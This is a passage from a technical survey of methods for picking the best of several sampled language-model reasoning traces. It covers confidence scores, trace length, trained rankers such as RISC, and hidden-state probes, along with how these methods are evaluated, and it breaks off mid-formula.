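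A four-token vocabulary shows how self-certainty differs from log-probability. If the sampled token has probability 0.70 and the other three have 0.10 each, the self-certainty at that position is 0.43. If the other three instead have 0.29, 0.005 and 0.005, it rises to 1.66, even though the sampled token's log-probability is the same and one alternative is now much more likely. The formula weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so the score depends heavily on how little probability the generator gives the unlikely ones.

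In best-of-N tests on LiveBench-Math, self-certainty was the only confidence measure whose selection accuracy kept improving up to 64 traces. Accuracy with the others levelled off or declined after 16. The other measures also tended to give longer responses higher scores, while self-certainty did not.

It still lost to voting. On the MATH test set with 64 traces, picking the trace with the highest self-certainty gave 56.7% accuracy, against 63.4% for a majority vote and 49.1% for simply taking the first trace with a readable answer. Kang and colleagues therefore combined the two. They rank the N traces by self-certainty and give the trace at rank $r$ a vote of

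$$v(r)=(N-r+1)^p.$$

With $p=0$ this is a majority vote, and as $p$ grows it approaches best-of-N. In the eight-trace example with $p=1$, the answer 42 gets 18 points, 36 gets 10 and 40 gets 8, so the rule correctly returns 42. At $p=5$ the top-ranked trace outweighs all the others combined, and the rule returns 40. Unlike an ordinary weighted vote, the rule uses only the ranks of the scores, so rescaling them has no effect.

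The best setting on MATH, $p=1.2$, reached 64.1% accuracy, 0.7 points above the plain vote. Accuracy fell to 60.0% at $p=2$. The best $p$ also changed with the number of traces, so a developer needs some labelled problems to choose it, even though the score was meant to need no labels.

### PiCSAR: confidence in the reasoning and in the answer

Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, score the reasoning $r$ and the final answer $y$ separately and add the results:

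$$\text{score}(r,y)=\ln p(r\mid x)+\ln p(y\mid r,x).$$

The first term in PiCSAR's score is the summed log-probability of the reasoning. The second is the probability of the answer that the trace already reached, computed after appending an instruction to state the final answer. A variant, PiCSAR-N, divides the first term by the number of tokens in the reasoning.

That division largely determines which term matters. Suppose the generator gives its answer a probability of 0.5 after the short trace in the table above and 0.99 after the long one. The answer terms are then −0.69 and −0.01, which favours the long trace by 0.68. The summed reasoning terms favour the short trace by 9.9, so PiCSAR still picks the short trace. In PiCSAR-N the reasoning terms differ by only 0.12, so a moderate difference in answer confidence can outweigh them.

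With six traces from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, PiCSAR scored 53.3%, PiCSAR-N 51.5% and a majority vote 46.3%. Coverage was 72.8%. The lead over voting looks inflated because the vote was a weak baseline. It scored below greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and got 50.4% with a single answer. PiCSAR beat greedy decoding by 2.9 points. When Kang and colleagues used the same model on the full MATH test set, a vote over eight traces scored 58.6% and greedy decoding 48.0%.

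Leang and colleagues also split the Llama traces at the median of each term. Of the traces above both medians, 71.7% were correct, compared with 31.6% of those below both. Each median is taken over traces from different problems, so part of this gap may only reflect differences in problem difficulty.

### DeepConf: the least confident stretch of a trace

An average over thousands of tokens can hide a short stretch where the reasoning went wrong. DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, developed at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, looks for such stretches. The confidence at position $i$ is

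$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_i(j),$$

where $P_i(1),\dots,P_i(k)$ are the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens. This is self-certainty restricted to the top candidates, apart from a constant. The minus sign makes the formula look backwards, but a peaked distribution leaves very little probability for the runners-up, and their large negative logarithms raise the score. With $k=2$, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, and 0.98 and 0.02 give 1.97.

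DeepConf averages $C_i$ over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens, to get a *group confidence* at each position. It then scores each trace by its lowest group confidence, the mean of its lowest 10% of group confidences, or its *tail confidence*, which is the average $C_i$ over the last 2,048 tokens. It keeps the top 10% or 90% of traces by that score and takes a vote weighted by confidence.

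The table gives accuracy with 512 traces per problem. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, and DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3-8B model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Generator and test | One trace | Majority vote | Vote weighted by mean confidence | Top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
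| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Weighting the votes by mean confidence changed almost nothing, so the gains come from discarding 90% of the traces. Discarding traces can also lower accuracy, as it did for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, and Fu and colleagues attribute that loss to wrong traces with high confidence. Each test has 30 problems, so the largest gain in the table is about four problems and the loss on HMMT is about one.

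The online version of DeepConf saves tokens by stopping weak traces early. It first generates 16 complete traces and sets a threshold from the lowest group confidence in each. In the stricter setting, only about one new trace in ten would stay above the threshold to the end. The method stops a new trace as soon as its group confidence falls below the threshold, and it stops sampling once one answer holds 95% of the vote weight. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this used 85% fewer tokens than a 512-trace vote and scored 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the vote. Part of the saving comes from stopping once the answers agree, which would work without any confidence score.

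Later tests found smaller effects. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning (2026)* reports that, with 128 traces per question, DeepConf-style scores changed the majority vote only marginally unless the filter kept only 10% of the traces. That leaves about 13 traces, compared with 51 in the original experiments, and 13 may be too few for a reliable vote.

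### How much of confidence is length

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested whether DeepConf's lowest group confidence does more than identify short traces. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generated 16 traces for each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. Mallappa computed the score's AUC within each problem and averaged it over problems with both right and wrong answers. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line predicting the score from the logarithm of trace length and computed the AUC of the residuals.

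| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest group confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

After controlling for length, the confidence score is no better than chance. The score depends on length partly because it takes the minimum over windows, and longer traces have more windows. If each window independently had a 10% chance of falling below some level, at least one would do so in 41% of traces with five windows and 88% of traces with twenty, even if the traces were equally sound. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would nearly remove this effect if confidence varied independently from token to token, but it drifts slowly. Within single MATH-500 traces, the lowest group confidence fell by 0.74 as the portion examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. Shuffling the tokens, which keeps their values but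 removes the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15.

Mallappa also simulated early stopping on these traces. With half the compute needed for all 16 traces, sampling fewer traces scored 90.0% on MATH-500, while the best confidence-based rule scored 88.4%. On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

These results show that an experiment on confidence needs length as a baseline, which the main DeepConf comparisons lack. They don't refute the gains that Fu and colleagues found with larger models and harder problems. Many of Mallappa's traces were shorter than one window, which makes the lowest group confidence the same as the mean, and only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong answers.

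### Longer traces, then shorter ones

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, favored traces with more steps. They sampled 50 traces per problem from GPT-3 and Codex, counted each line as a step, and let only the traces with the most steps vote. Keeping the top 30 to 40 worked best, and a vote among the traces with the fewest steps was always worse than a vote among all 50. The accuracy gains over a vote among all 50 were small on the GSM8K test set, from 71.5% to 72.6% for GPT-3 and from 82.6% to 82.9% for Codex.

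The preference reverses in favor of shorter traces for reasoning models, which are trained to deliberate at length before answering. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) drew 20 traces per question and compared the shortest, a random one and the longest, excluding traces that hit the token limit. The table gives average accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

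| Generator | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

For every model, choosing the longest trace lowers accuracy more than choosing the shortest raises it. Length is therefore more useful for rejecting bad traces than for finding the best one. Hassid and colleagues' method uses length this way. It runs several traces in parallel, stops them all when the first three finish thinking, and takes a vote among those three. This beat the ordinary majority vote at equal compute on the mathematics tests. The GPT-3 experiments also worked by dropping a minority of traces, but they dropped the shortest ones rather than the longest.

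The preference for short traces holds only among traces for the same question. Harder questions still needed longer traces, with the Nemotron model averaging 5,700 tokens on the easiest third of questions and 16,600 on the hardest third.

The reversal most likely occurs because the two kinds of model write longer traces for different reasons. GPT-3 and Codex rarely went back over their work, so a short trace often meant a skipped step. Fu, Peng and their co-authors had hoped that favouring long traces would avoid such shortcuts. A reasoning model keeps going when an attempt fails, which makes its traces longer. In Hassid and colleagues' mathematics traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrong traces contained 352 words that signal backtracking, such as "wait" and "alternatively", compared with 95 in correct traces. *Re²* (2026), which used 128 samples per problem, also found that shorter traces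 for the same problem were more accurate, and suggests poor early steps as the cause. The generator did worse when it continued from the opening of an unpromising trace than when it started afresh, and the drop grew with the length of the opening.

Some long traces reach the right answer and then abandon it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) compared models' final answers with those they would have given if stopped at the first correct point. Stopping there was more accurate, though no selector could do it without the answer key. Training may encourage models to continue past that point. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, show mathematically that rewarding only correct answers gives a model no incentive to stop at any finite length. In correct traces from four reasoning models, an average of 61% to 93% of the steps came after the model could already give the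 right answer.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, give the most direct evidence on what length is a proxy for. They paired shorter and longer traces that came from the same model and followed the same plan, with the longer trace having at least 1.5 times as many tokens. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy correlated at −0.25. When the plan was held fixed, the longer trace was only half a percentage point less accurate across 13 reasoning models on MATH-500. For models that were not reasoning, longer traces were more accurate on GSM8K, by 7.9 points with Mistral-7B and 4.6 points with Qwen3-0.6B when its thinking mode was off. Where length helped, the gain came from text that checked the result, while restating or elaborating made no difference.

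Length can still be a good selector for reasoning models even though it does not cause the errors, because it indicates which attempts ran into trouble. But whether longer or shorter attempts are more likely to be correct depends on the generator, so a developer who switches models has to check this again on labelled problems.

### A test on two tasks, and the inverse reasoning model

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) compared several of these rules on the same traces, generated by Qwen3-0.6B after reinforcement learning had stopped improving it. The tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, in which the model must combine four given numbers in an arithmetic expression to reach a target.

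Korman's own selector is a second language model that runs in the reverse direction. Given a question $P$ and an answer $A$, it generates the reasoning $C$ that might connect them. It starts as a copy of the generator and trains on the generator's correct traces, with the loss

$$L=-\ln q(C\mid P,A)+\lambda\max\big(m-(\ell_+-\ell_-),\,0\big).$$

The first term trains the inverse model $q$ to reproduce correct reasoning. The second penalises the model unless $\ell_+$ exceeds $\ell_-$ by at least the margin $m$, where $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the average log-probabilities per token that it gives to right and wrong traces of the same question. Without the second term, the model tended to ignore the answer. To score a new trace, the inverse model is given the question and the trace's own answer, and the score is the average log-probability it assigns to the reasoning. Scoring takes one pass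 and needs no answer key, but training requires labelled traces, so this method is a trained verifier, unlike the others in the comparison.

The next table gives the share of questions for which the trace selected from 32 is correct. It covers only questions with both right and wrong traces (3,483 for Countdown and 472 for GSM8K), so a perfect selector would score 100%.

| Selector | Countdown | GSM8K |
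|---|---|---|
| Inverse model | 96.9 | 76.5 |
| Shortest trace | 86.9 | 69.9 |
| Generator's log-probability | 75.7 | 63.1 |
| Majority vote | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| Random trace | 56.1 | 63.8 |

Selecting answers by the generator's own log-probability beats random choice by almost 20 points on Countdown. On GSM8K it is no better than random, since the gap of 0.7 points is only about three questions. PaLM-540B's probabilities had also been uninformative on GSM8K. So a confidence score's good result on one task is weak evidence that it will work on another, even with the same generator.

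Choosing the shortest trace beats choosing at random on both Countdown and GSM8K. It works much better on Countdown, where Korman notes that a long trace often means the model tried many combinations without success. On GSM8K it scores 5.5 points below the vote. No single training-free rule is best on both tasks, which is a reason to learn weights for several features from labelled traces, as the RISC ranker does.

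The inverse model's 96.9% needs some context. A Countdown answer is a full expression, so it reveals most of the solution, and a few lines of code could check it perfectly. A GSM8K answer is a single number that says little about the steps behind it. Splitting the questions by whether correct traces were in the minority shows where the inverse model helps:

| | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct traces in the minority** | 1,387 questions | 141 questions |
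| Inverse model | 92.9 | 38.3 |
| Majority vote | 38.8 | 19.3 |
| Random trace | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| **Other questions** | 2,096 questions | 331 questions |
| Inverse model | 99.5 | 92.7 |
| Majority vote | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| Random trace | 81.6 | 84.8 |

The vote can still succeed when correct traces are in the minority, because the wrong traces may give many different answers. On GSM8K, the inverse model got about 27 more questions right than the vote did among the 141 where correct traces were in the minority, but about 23 fewer among the rest, so their overall accuracy is almost the same.

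The inverse model has a clearer advantage when only a few traces can be sampled, since it can score a single trace while a vote needs several to agree. Korman used it to select the first trace that scored above a threshold and compared it with a vote that stopped once one answer led by a set margin. At about two traces per question on GSM8K, the inverse model was right 74.7% of the time and the vote 69.4%. At about eight traces, they were right 76.2% and 75.6% of the time.

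## RISC, a ranker trained on five trajectory features

Different training-free rules worked better on each of Korman's two tasks, and a developer can't know in advance which one to trust. A developer can instead compute several features and use labelled questions to learn how to combine them. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) does this with RISC (Ranking-Improved Self-Consistency). The ranker consists of several hundred small decision trees, and a sentence-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters supplies three of its five inputs.

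### From 99 traces to five numbers per answer

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes 99 traces for each question. RISC groups them by final answer and scores each distinct answer rather than each trace. One question in PopQA, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia subjects, asks who wrote *Intensity*. The 99 traces gave ten different answers, including these three:

| Answer | Traces | Length | Ratio to best | Distance to centroid |
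|---|---|---|---|---|
| stephen king | 47 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.310 |
| dean koontz (correct) | 42 | 11 | 0.89 | 0.386 |
| steven king | 1 | 11 | 0.02 | 0.532 |

*Answer length* is the number of characters in the final answer. Correct answers are often short names or numbers, while a malformed answer may contain half a sentence of explanation.

*Ratio to best* divides $n_a$, the number of traces that give answer $a$, by the count for the most frequent answer:

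$$\frac{n_a}{\max_b n_b}.$$

*Distance to the answer centroid* uses embeddings, which are vectors that place texts with similar meanings close together. If $V_a$ is the embedding of answer $a$, the centroid $C$ and the distance $d_a$ are

$$C=\frac{\sum_b n_b V_b}{\sum_b n_b},\qquad d_a=\lVert V_a-C\rVert^2.$$

Frequent answers pull the centroid towards them, so this feature partly repeats the information in the vote. It also credits near-duplicates. The trace that answered "steven king" moves the centroid towards "stephen king", whereas an exact-match vote counts the two spellings as different answers.

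*Worst-step coherence* looks for a step that strays from the rest of the reasoning. For a trace $t$ with step embeddings $s_{t,j}$ and average embedding $c_t$, it takes the lowest cosine similarity between any step and the average. It then averages the result over $T_a$, the set of traces that give answer $a$:

$$\frac{1}{|T_a|}\sum_{t\in T_a}\min_j\cos(s_{t,j},c_t).$$

An example from Marina and colleagues suggests that this signal is weak. The question is when the manager who recruited David Beckham managed Manchester United. One trace correctly answers 1986 to 2013, and its lowest similarity is 0.741. Another answers "Sir Alex Ferguson", which is not a period of time, and its lowest similarity is 0.727. The step with that value correctly identifies Ferguson as the manager. Like DeepConf's lowest group confidence, the feature is a minimum, so it tends to fall as a trace gets longer.

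*Shared checkpoints* counts the stages of reasoning that traces with the same answer have in common. RISC embeds every prefix of a trace (step 1, steps 1 to 2, and so on). Two prefixes from different traces match if they end at a similar relative depth and their embeddings are similar enough. A prefix is a checkpoint, with $z_{t,j}=1$, if it matches prefixes from at least a set fraction of the other traces with that answer. The feature is

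$$\sum_{t\in T_a}\sum_j z_{t,j}.$$

Because this is a sum over traces and not an average, it too grows with the number of votes.

### The LambdaRank objective

The ranker trains on questions with known answers. Marina and colleagues dropped questions whose candidates were all right or all wrong, since these give the ranker nothing to rank, and held out 20% of the remaining questions for validation. To make the ranker work with fewer than 99 traces, they included each question several times, keeping only its first $n$ traces for different values of $n$. They kept all versions of a question in the same split.

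The objective builds on RankNet, whose loss for a correct answer $i$ and a wrong answer $j$ to the same question is $-\ln\sigma(s_i-s_j)$, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the answers' scores (derived in *Deep Neural Network for Learning to Rank Query-Text Pairs*, 2018). Montgomery and colleagues used the same loss for their discriminative verifier. LambdaRank multiplies each pair's gradient by $|\Delta\text{NDCG}_{ij}|$, the change in ranking quality from swapping the two answers. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives a correct answer at rank $r$ a credit of $1/\log_2(r+1)$ and divides the total by the highest possible total.

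When only one answer is correct, moving it from rank 2 to rank 1 raises NDCG by 0.37, while moving it from rank 10 to rank 9 raises NDCG by 0.012. Training therefore gives the first swap about 30 times as much weight. The AUC weights both swaps equally. *Top Rank Optimization in Linear Time* (2014) describes this equal weighting as a general limitation of the AUC, and it matters here because a selector submits only the top answer.

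### Results on three datasets

Marina and colleagues tested RISC on PopQA, MATH-500 and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, which the generator did not see. The table shows how many traces a majority vote needs to match RISC, and RISC's relative gain in accuracy when both use the same number of traces.

| Test set | Vote to match RISC with 5 | With 10 | With 15 | Gain at 5 traces | At 50 | At 99 |
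|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 13 | 35 | 50 | 6.1% | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| HotpotQA | 8 | 20 | 42 | 6.0% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| MATH-500 | 8 | 14 | 21 | 4.8% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

On PopQA, RISC with 18 traces was more accurate than a vote over all 99. Accuracy on PopQA is around 35%, so a relative gain of 6.8% is only a little over two percentage points. RISC can still use far fewer traces because the vote improves so slowly that it needs dozens more to gain two points.

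RISC also beat CISC over most of the range. CISC, introduced in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025), is a vote that weights each trace by the generator's own estimate of how likely the trace is to be right. CISC needs labelled data only to tune one temperature, while RISC needs a labelled training set.

RISC saves fewer traces on mathematics, and its advantage there is less certain. It beat the best accuracy the vote reached with any number of traces by 0.3% when using 75 traces and by 2.9% when using 99. Adding 24 traces to the same pool should change little, so this jump suggests that the measurements are noisy. Marina and colleagues think their features suit question answering better because correctness in mathematics can depend on details of intermediate steps.

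The paper's illustration of shared checkpoints supports this explanation. The problem is to factor $x^8+3x^4-4$ completely and add up the values of the factors at $x=1$, which gives 10. One trace uses a false factorisation and the other leaves $x^4+4$ unfactored, and both reach 9. The embedding model gives their factorisation steps a similarity of 0.82, so the feature counts two different mistakes as shared reasoning.

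With a second generator, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, RISC consistently beat the baselines on HotpotQA and MATH-500 but not on PopQA. The researchers suspect that too few PopQA questions had both right and wrong candidates to train on. The gain on MATH-500 was larger than with Llama, but mostly because Olmo's wrong majority answers often came from traces that stopped before giving a final answer, which are easier to recognise than finished traces that contain an error.

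### What the ranker relies on

Marina and colleagues retrained the ranker without one or two of its features. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, averaged over budgets from 1 to 99 traces.

| Removed | PopQA | HotpotQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | −3.9% | −6.5% | −2.0% |
| Distance to centroid | −3.3% | −5.3% | −0.9% |
| Ratio to best | −0.3% | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Worst-step coherence | −0.2% | +0.1% | −0.5% |
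| Shared checkpoints | −0.2% | −1.0% | +0.1% |
| Ratio to best and shared checkpoints | −0.3% | −1.4% | −5.7% |

On the two question-answering sets, the most useful features describe the answer rather than the reasoning. Removing answer length erases roughly all of RISC's lead over the vote on HotpotQA. Part of the effect may come from the scoring rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference answer. An answer that mentions two names has two chances to be right, and a ranker can learn to favor such answers.

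On MATH-500, removing ratio to best or shared checkpoints alone makes little difference, but removing both lowers performance by 5.7%. Marina and colleagues conclude that the ranker relies on the combination. A simpler explanation is that the features are redundant. Both grow with the number of traces behind an answer, so the ranker can lose one and still recover the vote from the other.

Decision trees, unlike a fixed weighted sum of the features, can also make the effect of one feature depend on another. On PopQA, being near the centroid raises an answer's score from the ranker more when the answer is not the most frequent one, as with Dean Koontz in the example.

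The learned combination transfers poorly to mathematics. The next table gives average accuracy for each pairing of training and test data.

| Trained on | PopQA | HotpotQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 35.6 | 32.4 | 52.4 |
| HotpotQA | 35.0 | 33.9 | 49.9 |
| MATH-500 | 33.1 | 31.4 | 59.8 |

The RISC paper calls a result competitive if it is within 10% of the in-domain score, but RISC's entire gain over a plain vote is usually smaller than that. The reported gains imply that a plain vote averages roughly 57% on MATH-500, and either question-answering ranker would do worse than the vote there.

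### Ranking within a problem and classifying across problems

RISC learns only from comparisons between answers to the same question. The 2021 mathematics verifier was instead a classifier, trained to separate right traces from wrong ones across the whole dataset. A classifier can do this well by recognising which problems are easy. That raises its pooled AUC but doesn't help it choose between answers to the same question.

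Suppose a generator produces ten traces of an easy problem, nine of them right, and ten of a hard problem, one of them right. A verifier gives 0.9 to every trace of the easy problem and 0.1 to every trace of the hard one. The ten right and ten wrong traces form 100 pairs:

| Right trace from | Wrong trace from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 81 | 81 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
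| Hard problem | Hard problem | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUC is therefore 0.90, and the scores are perfectly calibrated. But the AUC within each problem is 0.5, so the scores are useless for selecting among its trajectories.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) expresses the pooled figure as a weighted average:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}.$$

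Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both traces come from the same problem. In the example $\lambda$ is 0.18, so the pooled AUC is $0.18\times0.5+0.82\times0.988=0.90$. In a dataset with hundreds of problems $\lambda$ is much smaller, because most pairs combine traces from different problems. With one trace per problem $\lambda$ is zero, and the pooled AUC does not measure selection at all.

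In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), 99% of the pairs came from different questions. The logit gap, which measures the generator's certainty about each token, had a pooled AUC of 0.799 but only 0.583 on pairs from the same question. The AUC of the software-patch verifier that Iyengar measured fell only from 0.79 to 0.75, on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified with 22 attempts each. The patch verifier's scores also followed difficulty to some extent, since an issue's average score had a correlation of 0.59 with its solve rate. The two scores have similar pooled AUCs, but the patch verifier is much better at choosing between attempts.

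Good calibration can be just as misleading. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested four confidence scores with nine generators on four datasets. For each score, they measured how often a correct trace scored higher than an incorrect trace for the same question, and how many traces CISC saved over a plain vote when CISC used ten.

| Confidence score | Calibration error | Right trace scores higher | Traces saved |
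|---|---|---|---|
| Generator states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Generator states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Average token probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

P(True) is the probability the generator assigns to the token "1" when prompted to rate its trace as 0 or 1. The best-calibrated score saved the fewest traces. The within-question measure put all four scores in the right order, though a random ordering would do so one time in 24.

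### When the better classifier selects worse

The pairwise loss depends only on $s_i-s_j$, so any part of the score that is the same for every trace of a problem cancels out. A ranker therefore gains nothing from a term for problem difficulty, whereas a classifier does gain from one and can even learn the wrong preference as a result.

Suppose that, among the same twenty traces, the right traces for the easy problem have six steps and the wrong one has five, while the right trace for the hard problem has twelve steps and the wrong ones have eleven. Within each problem, right traces are longer than wrong ones, but most right traces are short because they belong to the easy problem. A simple classifier that uses only the number of steps learns to score short traces higher. Its pooled AUC is 0.81, but it selects a wrong trace for both problems. A pairwise ranker learns to score long traces higher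 and selects a right trace for both problems, with a pooled AUC of 0.19.

Yudin reports a milder version of this reversal with real traces. Yudin trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's hidden states, using the mean, the standard deviation and the last token's activations at eight layers. A binary classifier could be worse at selecting traces than a probe trained with the RankNet loss, even when the classifier had a higher cross-validated AUC.

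With four traces per question on TriviaQA, the pairwise probe reached 56.4% accuracy and the majority vote 51.3%. On MATH, the probe led by 0.6 points with four traces, which was not statistically significant, and by 2.1 points with two. The two-trace baseline is weak, because a vote between two traces can never do better than picking one of them at random.

Another way to keep difficulty out of a probe is to remove it from the input. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, centres the activations within each problem before fitting the probe, which leaves only the differences between attempts at the same problem.

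Hidden states seem to contain some information of this kind. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe that reads the first 48 tokens of an answer. On 73 held-out pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (95% interval 64% to 83%). Log-probabilities combined with question features did so 52% of the time. The question features are identical for both answers in a pair, so they cannot separate the two by themselves.

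### The small verifier in Landscape of Thoughts

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, built another small verifier from trajectory features, this time for multiple-choice questions. After each sentence of a trace, they compute how probable the generator finds each answer option $c$, given $s_i$, the question and the reasoning so far. They convert this into a distance,

$$d(s_i,c)=p(c\mid s_i)^{-1/|c|},$$

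where $|c|$ is the option's length in tokens, and scale the distances to sum to one. A second feature, consistency, records whether the option closest at that point is also the closest at the end.

These features describe how a trace approaches its answer. Wrong traces often settled on an option 20% to 40% of the way through, while right traces usually settled in the last fifth. The verifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees to classify each trace as right or wrong. It is trained on traces from only 20 questions per dataset, and its outputs are used as weights in a majority vote. The method requires one evaluation per sentence and option, or about 70 for a 14-sentence trace with five options, whereas a typical reward model processes the trace once.

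The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an unweighted vote with ten traces. AQuA contains algebra word problems, MMLU covers academic subjects, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

| Tested on | Trained on AQuA | MMLU | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | +0.7 | 0 | 0 | +1.7 |
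| MMLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| StrategyQA | +4.5 | +3.5 | +6.0 | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA | +1.0 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |

No verifier improved accuracy on MMLU, including the one trained on it. Eight of the twelve transfers to another dataset left accuracy unchanged. For example, the verifier trained on CommonsenseQA left accuracy on StrategyQA at 37%.

Transfer between generators was similarly uneven. A verifier trained on traces from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model by 5.5 points. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model stayed at 60% with all four verifiers Zhou and colleagues applied, including the one trained on its own traces.

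The largest gains, on StrategyQA, are hard to interpret. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, but the unweighted vote scored only 37%. In a separate test with Llama-3.2-3B, the vote levelled off near 30%, while the verifier reached 66% with 50 traces. If the vote's failures were all wrong yes-or-no answers rather than unusable output, reversing all its answers would have scored about 70%. The verifier could therefore have gained much of its lead by learning that the generator's most common answer was usually wrong, without distinguishing good reasoning from bad.

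The test may also have leaked the correct answers to the verifier. To plot many questions together, Zhou and colleagues reorder the options so that the distance to the correct answer always comes first, and they test the verifier on the same data that they plot. If the verifier received its test features in that order, the order revealed which option was correct.

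## The Multi-Sequence Verifier and calibration

RISC and the Landscape of Thoughts verifier learn from hand-designed features. ReProbe and Yudin's probes use the generator's hidden states, which are vectors of several thousand numbers that each layer computes for every token. The generator computes these vectors anyway, so the verifiers can be very small. The simplest ones use one vector per answer.

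### A probe on one hidden state

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to judge each of these intermediate answers. They split each reasoning trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt, and had another language model extract the answer from each piece and mark it right or wrong. The probe is a two-layer network that takes the final-layer hidden state at the last token of a piece and returns a probability $p$ that the answer is right.

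With R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, 77% of the intermediate answers were right. To offset such imbalances, the loss gives right answers a different weight:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w\alpha\,y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the ratio of wrong to right answers in the training data, and $\alpha$ is a setting the researchers tuned. The weight distorts the probabilities, because the loss is lowest when the predicted odds are $w\alpha$ times the true odds. With $w=0.3$ and $\alpha=1$, an answer with a 90% chance of being right would get a predicted probability of 0.73. The probe's calibration error on MATH was only 0.03, so the tuning presumably removed most of the distortion.

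Calibration did not carry over to different problems. The table shows probes for the same generator, all tested on AIME 2025. KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Trained on | AUC | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier AIME problems | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| KnowLogic | 0.81 | 0.31 |

A verifier can rank answers well on a new dataset even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated there. The probe trained on KnowLogic ranked AIME answers as well as the probe trained on AIME, but its probabilities were off by 31 percentage points on average.

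These AUCs are pooled across problems, so they don't show how well the probe would choose among traces for the same problem. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested a confidence signal that distinguished right from wrong answers across questions, but not detectably among answers to the same question.

### Scoring every step

*TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang et al., 2025) scores a whole trace using a frozen Qwen3-8B generator's hidden state at the end of each step. A 0.6-billion-parameter language model takes these vectors as input and outputs three probabilities for each step, for right ($p^r$), wrong ($p^w$) and a "buffer" class ($p^b$). The trace's score is the average of $p^r$ over its steps.

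Yu and colleagues had labels only for final answers, so they gave every step the label of its trace. That makes many labels false, since a failed trace may contain twenty sound steps before its first mistake. The buffer class is meant to absorb this noise. For a trace with $T$ steps and label $y$, the loss is

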